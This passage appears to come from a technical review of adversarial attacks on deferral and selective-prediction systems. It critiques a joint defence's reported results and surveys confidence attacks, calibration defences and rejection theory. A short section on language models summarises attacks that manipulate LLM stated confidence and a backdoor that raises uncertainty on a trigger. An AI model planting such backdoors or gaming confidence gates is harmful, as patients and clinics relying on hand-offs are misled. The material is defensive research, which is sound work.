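The adversarial loss again adds up the costs of every agent the attacker can make the rejector choose. The experts' costs stay at their clean values, as in the two-stage tests, but the predictor's cost is its largest error anywhere in the ball. This can overstate the danger, because the record on which the predictor errs most may be one the rejector would send to an expert.

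Suppose that for one record, the predictor's error is 0.03 without an attack and at most 0.12 under attack, while deferring to an expert has a loss of 0.08, including the fee. To guard against an attack, the rejector should defer to the expert. If further training lowers the predictor's worst error to 0.05, the rejector should assign the record to the predictor instead. The best predictor also depends on the rejector, because large errors on records that always go to an expert don't affect the system's loss.

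Montreuil and colleagues' bound compares the trained predictor and rejector with the best pair in their two families. A bound on the rejector alone would show only that it is nearly the best rejector for its predictor, which may be poor. For the logistic loss, the factor is 1 instead of log 2, but the theorem relies on the same exponential function, so a near-tie breaks it too.

The surrogate also needs a correction that two-stage training could ignore. The deferral loss differs from the weighted count of agents not chosen by an amount that was constant when the agents were fixed. In one-stage regression, part of that amount, the predictor's cost times the number of experts minus one, changes during training, so the surrogate subtracts it. With three experts, whose softmax shares are p₂, p₃ and p₄, the predictor's cost then enters the ordinary logistic version with the coefficient

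−log p₂ − log p₃ − log p₄ − 2

This coefficient is always at least 3 · log 3 − 2, or about 1.30, so reducing the predictor's error always lowers the surrogate loss. The effect is strongest on records where the rejector gives all the experts small shares. RERM-R, the method for regression, minimises the smooth adversarial version of this surrogate over the predictor and the rejector together.

### Results on four data sets

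The main classification test uses CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. The classifier is a ResNet-4, as in the two-stage experiment on CIFAR-100. The three experts are larger networks (ResNet-16), each trained on part of the data. Alone, they reach 37.55%, 35.92% and 38.54% accuracy, and their fees are 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1. The attacker's budget is 8/255.

DermaMNIST contains photographs of skin lesions in seven classes. Each simulated expert is right with probability 0.85 on three assigned classes and guesses on the rest. The first two experts reach 28.48% and 30.52% accuracy, but the third reaches 71.72%, which implies that its three classes cover about 81% of the images.

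Communities and Crime is a data set for predicting crime rates in American communities. The system for it has a linear predictor and three small networks that serve as experts on different socio-economic factors. COIL 2000 contains an insurance company's customer records, and the system for it has a linear predictor and four experts. Each cell of the following table gives the result for a standard one-stage system first, then the result for the system with the defence. Lower RMSE is better.

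| | CIFAR-10, accuracy in % | DermaMNIST, accuracy in % | Communities and Crime, RMSE | COIL 2000, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.67 → 75.60 | 83.39 → 81.80 | 9.96 → 12.09 | 7.02 → 7.39 |
| Untargeted attack | 27.47 → 52.00 | 30.82 → 71.12 | 18.08 → 12.13 | 11.61 → 7.41 |
| Targeted attack | 19.80 → 68.67 | 27.08 → 80.65 | 56.74 → 19.67 | 8.31 → 7.40 |

On CIFAR-10, the standard system loses 55 points of accuracy under the untargeted attack and 63 under the targeted one, while the defended system loses 24 and 7. The defence helps under both attacks on all four data sets. An image counts as an error whether the system labelled it wrongly or sent it to an expert who did, so the share of the harm that came through deferral is unknown.

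On three of the four data sets, the untargeted attack harms the standard system less than a targeted attack does, as in the two-stage test on CIFAR-100. The difference is greatest on Communities and Crime, where the untargeted attack raises the error to 18.08 and the targeted one raises it to 56.74. The untargeted search evidently missed far worse perturbations within the same budget, perhaps because its objective also rewards harmless changes. The defended system's error of 12.13 in the untargeted test could therefore also be well below its true worst case.

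The regression attacks also allow large changes to the inputs. In the original Communities and Crime data, the features and crime rates run from 0 to 1. If the features were not rescaled and the budget applies to each one separately, the attacker's budget of 0.5 covers half of the range. On COIL 2000 the budget is 2, which would be two standard deviations for features with unit variance. A change that large could make a customer's record describe a different sort of customer, and the true value would probably change too.

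### The price on clean inputs

In their abstract in the 2026 conference proceedings, Montreuil and colleagues claim better robustness "while preserving clean performance". This is roughly right on DermaMNIST, where accuracy falls by 1.6 points, and on COIL 2000, where the error rises by 5%.

The claim is wrong on the two data sets in the main text. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by 7.1 points, which the paper plays down by calling the standard system's accuracy "slightly higher". Clean RMSE on Communities and Crime rises by 21%, from 9.96 to 12.09. Squared error, which such predictors usually minimise, rises by 47%.

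Whether the defence is worth using depends on how often attacks occur, because it adds errors on unattacked inputs. If all errors count equally, the defence is worthwhile on CIFAR-10 only when more than about 22% of inputs carry an untargeted attack, or more than about 13% carry a targeted one. On DermaMNIST, where it adds few errors on unattacked inputs, the threshold for untargeted attacks is 4%. Few clinics would expect attackers to alter even that share of their photographs. The calculation would change if attackers concentrated on the most dangerous cases, as the earlier example of a missed melanoma suggests they might.

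The paper also understates one of its own gains. It gives the reduction in targeted RMSE on Communities and Crime as "nearly 37%", but the error falls from 56.74 to 19.67, which is 37.07 units, or 65%. The mistake comes from reporting a difference as a percentage, as the paper also does for CIFAR-10, where its gains of more than 24% and nearly 49% are differences in percentage points. The revised text of May 2026, which appeared after the conference, still gives the 37% figure.

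### Which outcome the targeted attack forced

Montreuil and colleagues describe the target in their revised text as "a randomly selected target action". In an earlier version, they gave its number as 9. On CIFAR-10, the ten classes are numbered before the three experts, so 9 is a class whether numbering starts at zero or one.

The accuracy figures support the same conclusion. Sending every image to the weakest expert would have left accuracy at 35.92% if the experts' answers had stayed fixed, but the standard system's accuracy under attack was 19.80%. An attack that made the system label every image with the same class would leave accuracy at 10%, because each class makes up a tenth of the test images. If such an attack succeeded on about 87% of the images and accuracy on the rest stayed normal, the result would match the reported figure. Even if "randomly selected" means that a new target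 is drawn for each image, ten of the thirteen possible targets are classes.

The defended system's 68.67% on CIFAR-10 thus mainly measures how well it resists being pushed towards a wrong label. An attacker who wants to flood one expert with cases, or to collect that expert's fees, would instead push the system to defer to that expert, and the CIFAR-10 results give no separate figure for that attack. On DermaMNIST, the standard system's 27.08% is close to what the first two experts reach alone, so the attack may have forced deferral, but a partly successful push towards a rare class could give the same number.

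The regression data are more informative because their only possible targets are the predictor and the experts. The reported system errors seem to be in hundredths, since crime rates between 0 and 1 cannot produce an RMSE of 9.96. In the same units, the best expert working alone on Communities and Crime has an error of 54.42. The standard system's error of 56.74 under attack could mean that the attack sent nearly every community to this expert, about a quarter to the second expert, or about an eighth to the third.

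On COIL 2000, the first three experts have RMSEs of 0.0744, 0.0747 and 0.0741. The paper lists the fourth expert's as 0.831, about eleven times as high. If this is a misprint for 0.0831, it exactly matches the standard system's RMSE under the targeted attack. The attack would then have sent almost every customer to the fourth expert. That would be the clearest sign in these experiments that an attacker can control the routing of a jointly trained system.

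The defended system's errors on COIL 2000 are 7.39, 7.41 and 7.40 across the three tests. A rejector that sent every customer to the third expert would have an error of 7.41, and no attacker could change that, because the rejector would ignore its input and no longer choose case by case. RERM-R may have learned a better rule, but Montreuil and colleagues report no deferral rates that would distinguish the two.

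### The reported adversarial loss and the missing comparison

The paper also evaluates its summed loss on each data set. On CIFAR-10, the reported value falls from 0.75 to 0.52 with the defence. The 0.75 figure is too low. The standard system answers 80.2% of the images wrongly under the targeted attack, so if each error counts as a loss of 1, its average loss is at least 0.802. The summed loss covers all reachable outcomes, so it cannot be smaller than the loss from one of them. The DermaMNIST results have the same inconsistency, since the reported loss is 69.60 but the error rate under the targeted attack is 72.92%.

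In all eight cases, the reported loss is slightly higher than the error under the untargeted attack. For the standard system on CIFAR-10, for example, the error is 0.725 and the loss is 0.75. The reported values are probably this error plus the consultation fees. If so, they repeat the untargeted results and give no separate evidence about the loss that the theorems cover.

Montreuil and colleagues also compare their defended systems only with undefended ones. They regard a comparison with their two-stage defence as meaningless because the learning problem differs, and they say that adapting ordinary adversarial training to a classifier with deferral outputs is beyond the paper's scope. Ordinary adversarial training would be the natural comparison, and it needs only one search per image, whereas RERM-C needs thirteen on CIFAR-10. Without this comparison, readers cannot tell how much of the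 improvement comes from the new losses and how much from training on attacked images.

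## Attacks that make a wrong answer look confident

Many systems have no trained rejector and instead hand a case to an expert when the model's confidence score falls below a threshold. The score is usually the softmax probability of the predicted class. If the threshold is 0.80, a photograph that the model labels benign with a probability of 0.62 goes to a dermatologist. When that label is wrong, an attacker can cause a missed deferral by raising the score to 0.80 or higher without changing the label.

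### The risk-coverage curve

The coverage of such a system is the share of cases the model answers itself, and its selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Moving the threshold changes both, and plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve.

Suppose the model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and the clinic hands off the 100 cases with the lowest confidence scores. If 80 of these are errors, 20 of the 900 kept cases are wrong, which is a selective risk of 2.2% at 90% coverage. An attacker then raises the scores of all the errors above the threshold and lowers the scores of 80 correct answers below it. The clinic now hands off 100 correct answers and keeps all 100 errors, so the selective risk rises to 100/900, or 11.1%.

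The attack leaves the model's accuracy at 90% and the hand-off rate at 10%, so a clinic that monitors these two figures sees no change. If the dermatologist errs on 15% of the cases she receives, the system's errors per 1,000 cases rise from 35 to 115, which is more than the 100 the model would make alone.

The attack does change the model's error rates on both the cases it hands off and the cases it keeps. On handed-off cases, the rate falls from 80% to zero. The clinic can estimate this rate by recording the model's answer on each case and comparing it with the dermatologist's. To estimate the rate on kept cases, it can establish the true diagnosis for a random sample. In a sample of 100, it would find about 11 errors after the attack, compared with 2 before.

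The attacker also has to lower some confidence scores, because with a fixed threshold, raising only the scores of wrong answers would cut the hand-offs from 100 to 20, which the clinic would probably notice.

### The attack on confidence estimation

The line of work on such attacks starts with Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. Their attack, called ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation), treats each image as follows:

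1. Compute the gradient of the predicted label's score with respect to the pixels and keep only the signs.
2. If the label is right, move every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers the score. If it is wrong, move every value by ε in the direction that raises the score.
3. If the altered image still gets the same label, stop. Otherwise halve ε and try again, up to 15 times. If no attempt succeeds, leave the image as it was.

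The third step guarantees that accuracy stays the same. ACE takes one gradient step, while PGD takes several, and Galil and El-Yaniv expect an iterative version to do more harm.

An attacker with full access takes the gradient from the target model. For an attacker without that access, Galil and El-Yaniv take the gradient from ten substitute networks and query the target only for its predicted label. Both versions require the true label, which an attacker could approximate with another accurate model. Some attackers would not need the true label. An attacker trying to bankrupt a lender, for example, could raise the score of every "approve" decision.

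The main tests use ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which span 1,000 classes. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the attack budgets range from 0.00005 to 0.005 with access to the model and from 0.0005 to 0.05 without it. The earlier attacks used a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. A budget of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, so saving the picture in that format would round the change away. An attacker could use such a budget only by feeding unrounded pixel values directly to the system.

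Galil and El-Yaniv measure the damage by the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the selective risk averaged over all coverages. For comparison, this average equals the model's error rate r if the scores rank cases at random. If every error scores higher than every correct answer, the selective risk is 1 up to a coverage of r and r divided by the coverage after that, so the average is r · (1 − ln r). The table gives all values in percent.

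| Network | No attack | No access, 0.005 | No access, 0.05 | Full access, 0.005 | Random order | Worst order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 7.0 | 43.7 | 45.7 | 55.5 | 24.0 | 58.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 6.9 | 18.5 | 30.1 | 55.3 | 22.3 | 55.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.0 | 23.7 | 31.8 | 62.5 | 28.2 | 63.8 |
| DenseNet161 | 6.7 | 21.0 | 36.0 | 52.2 | 22.9 | 56.6 |
| VGG16 | 8.1 | 20.8 | 29.8 | 57.2 | 26.5 | 61.7 |

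With full access, the attack on EfficientNet-B0 comes within half a point of the worst possible ranking. Almost all of the network's 20% most confident answers are then wrong. (The paper's introduction says that about 20% of the most confident answers are wrong, but its curve and tables fit the stronger statement.) Without access, a budget of 0.05 makes every network's scores worse than random for choosing which cases to hand off. ResNet50 reaches that point at 0.005, probably because the ten substitutes were also ResNet50 networks.

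An average over all coverages exaggerates the harm to a system that keeps most of its cases. EfficientNet-B0 errs on 22.3% of images when it answers everything, so at 90% coverage its selective risk cannot exceed 22.3/0.9, or 24.8%. The attack can therefore remove the benefit of deferring cases but adds little further harm. At high coverage, a larger attack budget can also do less damage. When the attacker has no access to the model, a budget of 0.005 harms VGG16 more than one of 0.05 once the network keeps over 60% of the images, perhaps because a single long step overshoots.

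### Other ways to measure uncertainty

A deep ensemble averages the softmax probabilities of several networks, which helps against very small changes. When the attacker has full access and a budget of 0.0005, the average selective risk is 15.5% for five ResNet50 networks and 26.9% for one. At a budget of 0.005, the ensemble does only slightly better, with 52.3% against 55.5%.

Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with random units switched off and measures the entropy of the averaged output, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. An attack on the network's plain softmax score also works against this measure. For MobileNetV2 at 0.005, it raises the average selective risk to 62.3%, compared with 58.8% for an attack on the entropy itself.

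SelectiveNet comes closest to a trained rejector because it has a separate output that learns which cases to keep. One version, tested on CIFAR-10, keeps 64.8% of the images and mislabels 0.12% of those. After an attack with a budget of 0.005, it mislabels 7.96% of the images it keeps. The network mislabels 5.17% of all images, so if all of those were among the 64.8% it keeps, its error rate on kept images would be 5.17/64.8, or 7.98%. The attack therefore moved nearly every error into the kept group, even though it targeted the softmax score instead of the output that makes the selection.

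Galil and El-Yaniv also test an EfficientNet-B0 trained with AdvProp, a form of adversarial training. The training halves the damage at 0.0005, from 29.2% to 14.5%, but at 0.005 the network's average selective risk is 57.0%, slightly above the ordinary network's. This is a weak test of adversarial training as a defence, because AdvProp was designed to improve ordinary image recognition.

### Attacks on calibration

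A clinic that accepts one error in twenty might set its threshold at 0.95. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that the model is right on 95% of the cases it scores at 0.95. The expected calibration error measures miscalibration by sorting answers into bins by score and averaging the gap between score and accuracy over the bins.

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) tests attacks that lower all confidence scores, raise them all, randomise them, or raise them on errors and lower them on correct answers. The last, called maximum miscalibration, pushes scores in the same directions as ACE. On CIFAR-100, it raises the calibration error of a ResNet-50 from 0.052 to 0.606 while accuracy stays at 88.1%. The attacker sees only the network's outputs and needs an average of 73 queries per image.

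Calibration error can fail to reveal the attack that matters most for deferral, which raises all of the model's confidence scores. When Obadinma and colleagues run this attack on CIFAR-100, the average score reaches 0.996, so at most about 4% of the images can score below 0.90. The model is wrong on 11.9% of the images, so with a deferral threshold of 0.90, at least about two thirds of its errors would not be deferred. Yet the calibration error is only 0.124. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, the same attack reduces the calibration error from 0.035 to 0.028, because the model is right 96.6% of the time and was slightly underconfident before the attack. A clinic that monitored calibration would see an improvement while the model handed off fewer cases.

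The following table gives the calibration error of a ResNet-50 under the maximum miscalibration attack. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs.

| Defence | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.606 | 0.397 | 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.643 | 0.347 | 0.396 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 0.504 | 0.264 | 0.324 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.431 | 0.079 | 0.160 |
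| Adversarial Attack Against Attackers | 0.225 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| Compression scaling | 0.218 | 0.065 | 0.097 |

Temperature scaling, the standard way to calibrate a network, gives almost no protection. It divides the network's raw scores by a constant chosen on clean data. Galil and El-Yaniv suggested that training on their own kind of attack might help, but in this comparison such training protects less than ordinary adversarial training on all three data sets. Ordinary adversarial training, however, lowers accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 79.0%.

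Obadinma and colleagues' own defence, compression scaling, has the lowest error on two of the three sets. It moves low scores into a higher, narrower range, on the assumption that the model is usually right. This brings the average score closer to the accuracy but leaves the cases in the same order, so it does little to protect deferral. A clinic that hands off its 100 least confident cases would still hand off the same 100, including all the correct answers that the attacker put there.

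### Certified bounds

All these defences were tested against particular attacks, and a better attack might defeat them. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, seek a limit on calibration error for any attack that changes the input by no more than a set amount. They give deciding when to defer to a medical expert as one use of reliable confidence scores.

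Adversarial training is not enough to protect a model's calibration. On ImageNet, an attack with a budget of 2/255 raises the calibration error of a standard ResNet50 from 3.7% to 47.2%, and that of an adversarially trained one from 9.0% to 13.5%. A smaller rise does not necessarily mean a lower error. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network has a calibration error of 20.7% before any attack, which is higher than the 18.8% the standard network reaches under the worst attack at 8/255.

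The certificates rely on Gaussian smoothing, in which the system classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and averages the results. Because the average changes slowly as the image changes, it can be proved that the label stays the same within a certain radius and that the score stays within a certain range. The radius limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation.

Emde and colleagues use these ranges to bound the Brier score, the average squared gap between an answer's confidence score and its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). In the worst case, every right answer has the lowest score in its range and every wrong answer has the highest. A right answer with a range of 0.70 to 0.95 then contributes (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09, and a wrong one with a range of 0.50 to 0.80 contributes 0.80² = 0.64.

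The same ranges can also guarantee individual hand-offs. If the threshold is 0.85, the wrong answer in this example goes to the expert whatever the attacker does within the radius.

The calibration error is harder to bound, because a tiny change in a score can move an answer into another bin. Emde and colleagues treat finding the worst case as an optimisation problem over scores and bins, and solve it approximately. The solver may miss the true maximum, so its result is not a proven upper limit, unlike the Brier bound.

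They then fine-tune networks on images altered to harm calibration. On CIFAR-10, this lowers the approximate worst-case calibration error from 49.3% to 41.3% at a radius of 0.5 and from 56.4% to 47.1% at a radius of 1. At 0.05 the error falls only from 10.9% to 10.0%, and on ImageNet the gains are 1–2%. A radius of 0.5 is small, allowing a change of about 2.3/255 if the attacker spreads it evenly over a CIFAR-10 image. At that radius, scores could still differ from accuracy by about 41 points on average after fine-tuning, which is far too much for a clinic that relies on a threshold.

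### Language models

Thresholds on a language model's uncertainty can fail even without an attacker. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) finds that some models abstain unreliably when the decision depends on entropy alone. Adding a probe that estimates whether the answer is correct generally improves the risk-coverage trade-off on three question-answering benchmarks.

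Many applications have no access to a model's internal probabilities, so they prompt it to state its confidence in words or numbers. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) lower this stated confidence by altering the question. Their most effective word-level attack replaces, swaps and removes words. Averaged over GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, three data sets and four ways of asking, it reduces confidence on 42.5% of the questions, by 17.6 points where it succeeds. It also changes 42% of the answers that were originally right, so an accuracy check could reveal this attack but not ACE. They report that most common defences are ineffective or make matters worse. But lower confidence makes a threshold system hand off more cases, and these results give little evidence of how easily an attacker could make a wrong answer look certain.

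*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) describes two vision-language models, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, as "confidently misled". Inserting misleading reasoning into their prompts drives the probability of the correct option close to zero but changes the entropy only moderately. A threshold on entropy would therefore miss many of these errors. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) uses such a threshold as one component of its defence, assuming that adversarial inputs raise entropy.

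Other attacks leave the answer alone, as ACE does:

- *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) plants a backdoor in a language model, so that a trigger in the question raises its uncertainty without changing the predicted answer. The attacker needs to tamper with the model beforehand.
- *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) instructs a language model to write prompts that make another model confident when it is wrong and unconfident when it is right, with its accuracy unchanged.
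- *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) alters images slightly to shift a model's confidence while the text of the answer stays identical. This attack needs full access and a separate computation for each item, and it does not transfer to other models.

According to *JevAdvBench* (2026), researchers usually evaluate confidence-based abstention on benign inputs. The benchmark attacks both the answers and the confidence gate of Jev, a decision model that reads text. Classic edits, such as swapping in synonyms or adding distractor sentences, barely affect Jev, so a system that passes older robustness tests may still be untested against stronger attacks on its gate.

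*Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a training loss that penalises a model when small rewordings change its output more than its entropy would suggest. For each input the penalty is

the larger of 0 and (sensitivity − λ · entropy)

where λ sets how much entropy counts. If the sensitivity is 0.6, the entropy 0.4 and λ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.4. The model can reduce it by becoming more stable or by becoming less certain, and in a threshold system the second response would send fragile cases to an expert. It would also send more cases there when nobody is attacking.

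*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that, with high probability, keeps the error rate among answered questions below a set level. One of its two versions uses Hoeffding's inequality. In the clinic example, if the threshold is fixed in advance and 20 of the 900 kept cases are errors, the inequality bounds the true selective risk below 6.3% with 95% confidence. The guarantee assumes that the labelled examples and the later cases are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no particular order. An attacker who alters only the later cases breaks this assumption, and the selective risk can rise to 11.1% even though the bound was computed correctly.

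## Whether a system can be trained to hand off attacked inputs

SARD, the training method that Montreuil and colleagues propose for two-stage systems, tries to keep an altered image with the agent that was best for the clean one. A more cautious system could hand an expert every input that looks tampered with, which requires detecting the attack but not recovering the right answer. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that detection, which many researchers have assumed is the easier task, is not much easier if computing time is unlimited. A detector that withstands attacks of a given size can then be converted into a classifier that withstands attacks half that size.

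### From rejection to classification

Tramèr studies classifiers with one extra output, which rejects the input. Such a classifier is robust with rejection on an image, within a distance ε, if it meets two conditions:

- It labels the clean image correctly.
- It either rejects or correctly labels every altered image within ε.

The first condition rules out a classifier that rejects everything. An ordinary classifier cannot reject, so to be robust it has to label every image in the ball correctly.

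The theorem turns any classifier that is robust with rejection within ε into an ordinary classifier that is robust within ε/2 on at least as many images. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the original classifier. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all images within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.
3. If it rejects all of those too, guess.

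To prove that this works, let x be a clean image on which the original classifier is robust with rejection, and let x′ be an altered image within ε/2 of x. If the original classifier labels x′, the label is right because x′ is within ε of x. If it rejects x′, the search must succeed because the classifier accepts x, which is within ε/2 of x′. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is also right.

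The same holds if photographs differ only in the brightness of one pixel. An unaltered photograph of a benign mole has brightness 0, one of a melanoma has brightness 10, and the attacker can change either by up to 8. A classifier with rejection can answer "benign" below 2 and "melanoma" above 8, and reject everything from 2 to 8. The attacker cannot move the mole above 8 or the melanoma below 2, so neither gets the wrong label. A classifier without rejection cannot do this, because the attacker can move both photographs to 5, where any label is wrong for one of them.

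An attacker limited to 4 steps can move the mole to 4, where the original classifier rejects it. The new classifier then searches from 0 to 8, finds only points labelled "benign", and answers correctly. If the attacker moves the melanoma to 6, the search covers 2 to 10 and finds only points labelled "melanoma". Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

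The reverse also holds. An ordinary classifier that is robust within ε/2 can withstand attacks of up to ε if it rejects any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. If it accepts an image that the attacker has moved by up to ε, the point halfway back to the clean image has the same label. That point is within ε/2 of the clean image, so the label is right. The system also rejects clean images close to a decision boundary. Tramèr states this converse for any measure of distance, but the proof needs a halfway point, which exists for pixel changes but not for an attack that replaces one word in a sentence.

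### How much the inefficiency matters

An exhaustive search in the second step is impractical. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, changing each value by up to 4 steps allows 9³⁰⁷² versions, a number with 2,932 digits. Gradient methods can be used to look for an acceptable neighbour, but they are not guaranteed to find one.

The theorem therefore leaves open that an efficient classifier with rejection might exist where no efficient ordinary classifier is equally robust, so one could object that it doesn't limit any system that could be run in practice. Tramèr accepts this possibility, and also that proofs of purely computational hardness for robust classification do not carry over to detection. But the evidence suggests that robustness is limited by a lack of data rather than computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked training images but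 is less accurate on new ones. The construction needs no data beyond what the original classifier used, so a very good detector would still be surprising.

Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether published results are plausible. Of 14 detection methods, 12 had reported results that implied ordinary classifiers far more robust than any known. One detector for CIFAR-10 was reported to have 75% robust accuracy against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 2.9. This implies an ordinary classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a length of up to 1.45, but the best known one reached 30%. Most of the developers had tested only against fixed attacks that were not designed to fool the detector, and stronger attacks later broke many of the methods.

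The proven accuracy figures for certified defences closely match the factor of two in perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 39% against perturbations of up to 4/255 for an ordinary classifier, and 37% against perturbations of up to 8/255 for one that could reject inputs.

The converse is easier to use, because PGD can search for a nearby input that the network labels differently. In *Two Heads are Actually Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried this on adversarially trained networks. The table gives percentage accuracy under attack, counting a rejected altered image as a success.

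| Data and network | No rejection, 8/255 | No rejection, 4/255 | With rejection, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 47.8 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 42.9 | 60.2 | 60.1 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 18.1 | 30.7 | 30.7 |

Rejection adds 9 to 17 points, and in each case the result lands almost exactly on the figure for half the budget.

### Applying the theorem to deferral

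Tramèr does not discuss experts, so applying the theorem to deferral is an inference. Suppose that rejecting a photograph means sending it to the dermatologist. The theorem then covers the photographs that the system keeps and labels correctly when they are unaltered. If no attack within 8/255 can make the system mislabel any of them, then an ordinary classifier exists that is robust on all of them within 4/255. In 2021, the best ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 alone reached about 79% robust accuracy at that distance. A deferral system that kept 90% of clean CIFAR-10 images and protected all of them within 8/255 would therefore have implied a breakthrough in ordinary classification.

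The theorem sets no limit for photographs that the system hands off even when they are clean. If the system hands off every photograph, no change to an image file can make it give a wrong label, but the dermatologist has to label them all.

The number line also shows that a rejection zone makes wrong answers harder to cause but hand-offs easier to force. An ordinary classifier would switch labels at 5, which is 5 steps from each clean photograph, and the zone extends 3 steps to either side of that point. An attacker must therefore move a photograph more than 5 + 3 = 8 steps to cause a wrong answer, but only 5 − 3 = 2 steps to force a hand-off. Widening the zone by one step on each side increases the first distance by one step and reduces the second by one.

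### Classifiers that learn to reject

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, count the rejection of a clean image as an error but the rejection of an altered one as a success. They point out that without the first rule, a classifier could simply abstain on every input. Their simpler method takes an adversarially trained classifier and rejects every image within a margin γ of a decision boundary. Let F(r) be the share of clean images that the classifier mislabels or that lie less than r from a boundary. Then

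error on clean images = F(γ)

error under attack ≤ F(ε − γ)

When γ = ε/2, both are at most F(ε/2), the original classifier's error under an attack of half the size. This result therefore already contained Tramèr's factor of two.

Their other method, CARL, trains a network with an extra "abstain" class. On altered images, one version of its loss is −log(p(true class) + p(abstain)), which is low when the true class and abstaining together get most of the probability. On CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255, one CARL network labels 64.4% of clean images correctly and rejects 34.3%, and attacks cause a wrong answer on 28.2%. The margin method with γ = 4/255 does slightly worse, with 62.9% labelled correctly and 29.2% open to attack. The 28.2% for CARL combines the results of six attacks. The strongest alone succeeded on 22.3% of images, so testing with only one attack would have understated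 CARL's vulnerability.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, teach the network to become less confident as an image moves away from the clean original. The training target for an altered image mixes the true label with equal shares for all classes. At a distance r, the true label's weight in this mixture is

(1 − r/ε)^ρ

where ρ controls how quickly it falls. At test time, Stutz and colleagues apply a confidence threshold, set so that the system rejects at most 1% of correctly labelled clean images. They designed the method to make low confidence extend beyond the training budget, so that the system can also reject larger attacks and unfamiliar kinds.

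With ten classes, a budget of 0.3 and ρ = 10, the target for the true class is only 0.55 after a change of 0.02. The network therefore learns to give low confidence to images that it could easily have labelled. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) retested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*. The method rejected 1.82% of clean digits and achieved 75.5% robust accuracy with rejection against changes of up to 0.4. But for 99.3% of the digits, they found a change of at most 0.02 that triggered a rejection, so an attacker who wanted to flood an expert with cases would hardly need to alter the images.

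One way to discourage such rejections is to penalize them. In *ATRO*, Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020) set a fixed penalty c for rejecting an input, compared with 1 for a wrong answer, and train the classifier and the rejection function together on attacked inputs. They note that the system can reject all data if c is zero. Their loss is close to the deferral loss when deferring to the expert carries the same penalty on every case.

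On a small data set called "australian", with c = 0.2, their system has a loss of 0.131 under an attack of size 0.01, compared with 0.237 for adversarial training without rejection. (They call the loss "error", but it seems to include the penalty for rejections, since on another data set it equals exactly 0.2 times the rejection rate.) Under an attack of size 0.1, a hundred times larger than the one in training, the system rejects nothing and has a loss of 0.553, the same as every other method, so a strong enough attack can disable the rejection function along with the classifier.

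Kato and colleagues also train a network to tell aeroplanes from the other nine classes in CIFAR-10. Under an attack of 8/255, its error is 16.7%, about half that of a network without adversarial training. But if the test set has its usual proportions, always answering "not an aeroplane" would give an error of only 10%.

Chen and colleagues let the price depend on the size of the change. They argue that a system should be able to label a slightly altered image, so rejecting it should cost more than rejecting a heavily altered one. One of their price functions is

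price of rejection = (1 − r/ε)^t

With t = 2 and a budget of 8/255, rejecting an image after a change of 2/255 incurs a loss of 0.56, and after a change of 6/255, a loss of 0.06. The loss on each image is the largest an attacker can cause through either a wrong label or a rejection. Their main theorem shows that the trade-off on the number line is unavoidable in the worst case. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) reaches the related conclusion that, with two classes, more robustness reduces performance on clean inputs wherever the rejection zone lies.

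A penalty for deferring that shrinks as the alteration grows suits a self-driving car, which should not call for help over a faint smudge on a sign. It suits a clinic less well, because a dermatologist's time costs the same however much someone has altered the photograph.

Their defence, CPR, uses PGD at test time to search for a nearby image that the model labels differently, and rejects the input if it finds one. On CIFAR-10, the search radius is about 1.4/255, chosen to reject roughly 5% of correctly labelled clean images. When rejection is penalised only on clean images, CPR's loss within 8/255 is 0.429, compared with 0.500 for the best rival. It remains 0.429 when rejecting images changed by up to 0.8/255 is penalised as heavily as a wrong answer, so CPR avoids the oversensitivity of the confidence method. Within 16/255, CPR's loss is still 0.781, compared with 0.849 for the best rival.

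### Learning from the test inputs

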